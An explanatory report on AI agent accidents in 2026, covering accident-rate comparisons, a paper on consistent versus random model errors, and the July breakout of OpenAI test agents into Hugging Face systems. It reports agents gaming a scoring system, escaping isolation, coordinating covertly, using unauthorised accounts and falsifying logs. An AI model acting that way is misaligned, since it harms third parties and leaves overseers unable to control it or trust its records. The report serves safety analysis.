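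OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results, but both sets could be right. A developer can train a model to respect boundaries in the situations it has thought of, while AISI built its scenarios around a situation in which another model had failed. The overall failure rate then depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose Astra behaves well in 99.9% of ordinary tasks, and one task in 1,000 resembles AISI's simulation. Even if Astra failed in 29% of the unusual tasks, they would account for only about a fifth of all its failures, though possibly the most harmful ones.

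Anthropic searched a much larger number of runs for accidents after finding that its models had broken into real systems during tests. It scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. That is about one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, compared with one in 12 of AISI's runs. Claude could have overlooked some cases, and Anthropic counted only severe ones. Even so, the gap is far too large for differences between the models alone to explain, so an accident rate means little without a description of the conditions in which it was measured.

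### Whether errors become less consistent

An AI system can go wrong by pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or by making different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of error becomes more prominent as models grow and tasks lengthen. They split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part. A model that picks the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 has only bias. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when the model picks a different answer each time. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

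error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

Hägele and colleagues found most clearly that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because longer tasks are usually harder, so they also compared answers to the same question. The longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, although about as many were correct.

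Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

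Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This doesn't mean there will be more accidents. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.3 and a variance of 0.2, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, doubles from 40% to 80%, but variance falls by more than half and total error by four-fifths. A post on LessWrong argued that the paper overstated its case. The models the paper tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and a wrong answer to a science question is very different from an attack on someone's computers.

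The distinction between random and consistent failures may matter most for accidents when many copies of a system run at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are random, about ten copies fail on a typical day. If they are consistent, all 1,000 might work for 99 days and fail together on the hundredth, which would be much harder to cope with.

Random errors are also easier to correct. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't repeat and average an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's files.

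The paper makes an exception for badly specified goals. If training or testing rewards something other than what people want, more capable models may pursue it consistently, and bias could dominate their errors. Something like this happened in the largest AI accident of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

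METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work there. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

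According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private collections of source code and gained administrator control over part of the network. They also used accounts at other companies. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone's public models or datasets had changed.

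The agents were trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt writes that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the test's answers, but the METR investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. In either case, hundreds of agents consistently pursued an unintended goal for several days, so their behavior is hard to describe as a series of random mistakes.

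OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, as its report shows.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around this time a team noticed the message board | The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know its significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
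| 4–5 July | A server failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the server offline, fixed the known problems and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and reached the internet again | Responded after an alert on 19 July |

The first warning came on 8 May, when an agent was given an impossible task. It had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't access, and it tried to get around the block. AISI also thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. A test designer can fix an impossible task fairly easily, but must first notice that it is impossible.

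The server that the agents exploited was partly a safety measure. It supplied software so that agents wouldn't need direct internet access, but it became their main route out. A safety measure contributing to an accident seems to fit Perrow's account of normal accidents, but this one looks more preventable because OpenAI failed to act on repeated warnings.

The agents also seem to have adapted to the opportunity faster than the organisation did. The agents that built the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. The model may have learned to look for such a channel, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

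Communication between agents also undermines the simplest way of calculating the risk. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. There is a 70% chance that at least one will, but on average only 1.2 get out. If the first to succeed can tell all the others, the average rises to about 840, so adding agents makes an accident larger as well as more likely.

### Who stopped it and what changed

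Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, without knowing who was behind them. By Dubach's count, the agents had taken 17,613 logged actions by then. Hugging Face then reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

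AI providers' safeguards hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the logs, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it used an open model on its own computers instead. AI companies could avoid this problem by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the vulnerable server from its research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. In the longer term, it plans to introduce stricter network controls, monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central team for incidents. It also plans to use several independent safeguards against each danger, because a single flaw had let the agents out. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it already used for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It hadn't applied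 that monitoring to these tests, where it had deliberately removed safeguards from some of its most capable models.

AISI made similar changes after its own incident. It now requires a justification for internet access and checks that the intended solution works, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These specific improvements came within months, so people seem to be learning from AI accidents while the accidents are still survivable.

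But the investigations are much weaker than those in aviation. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

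Unlike aircraft, agents can also falsify the records that investigators rely on. They tried to tamper with logs during the attack, and 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

Other incidents disclosed in 2026 include the four break-ins by Claude models during misconfigured tests and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

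### Rate, severity and use

The evidence doesn't show that more capable AI systems generally have more accidents per task. Self-driving cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. For agents, AISI's simulation suggests the accident rate rises with capability, while OpenAI's tests suggest it falls. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed in the live tests, but capability may not be the reason, because different companies trained them in different ways.

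The evidence on severity is stronger, because an agent can't cause a large accident unless it is capable of one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test, published on 1 December 2026, in which AISI simulated a well-defended company network with no deliberate weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network's research section, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. The defences of a network like this one would probably have held against a Sol agent that went out of bounds, but they wouldn't have stopped an Astra agent.

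The test probably overstates what the newer models could do to a real company. No security staff were watching, some protections were off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models an easier way in than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But these conditions were the same for Sol, so they don't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

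None of this gives an estimate of the catastrophic share (q) for deaths on a large scale. Taking control of a simulated company's network is different from taking control of a hospital or a power grid, and even a successful attack on one of those might kill few people. The tests show that the largest harm an agent could do is growing, but they don't measure how large it is.

More capable systems also have more chances to cause accidents, because people give them more work and the price of a given task keeps falling. In AISI's December test, a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If accidents as severe as Anthropic's happened once in every 2.3 million runs, there would be about 430 in a billion runs. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the four accidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards.

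More operators will also have systems this capable. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as those in the July incidents would be freely available by early 2027. Some of the people running them will have no security team to notice when an agent does something it isn't allowed to do, and nobody will be able to switch off every copy.
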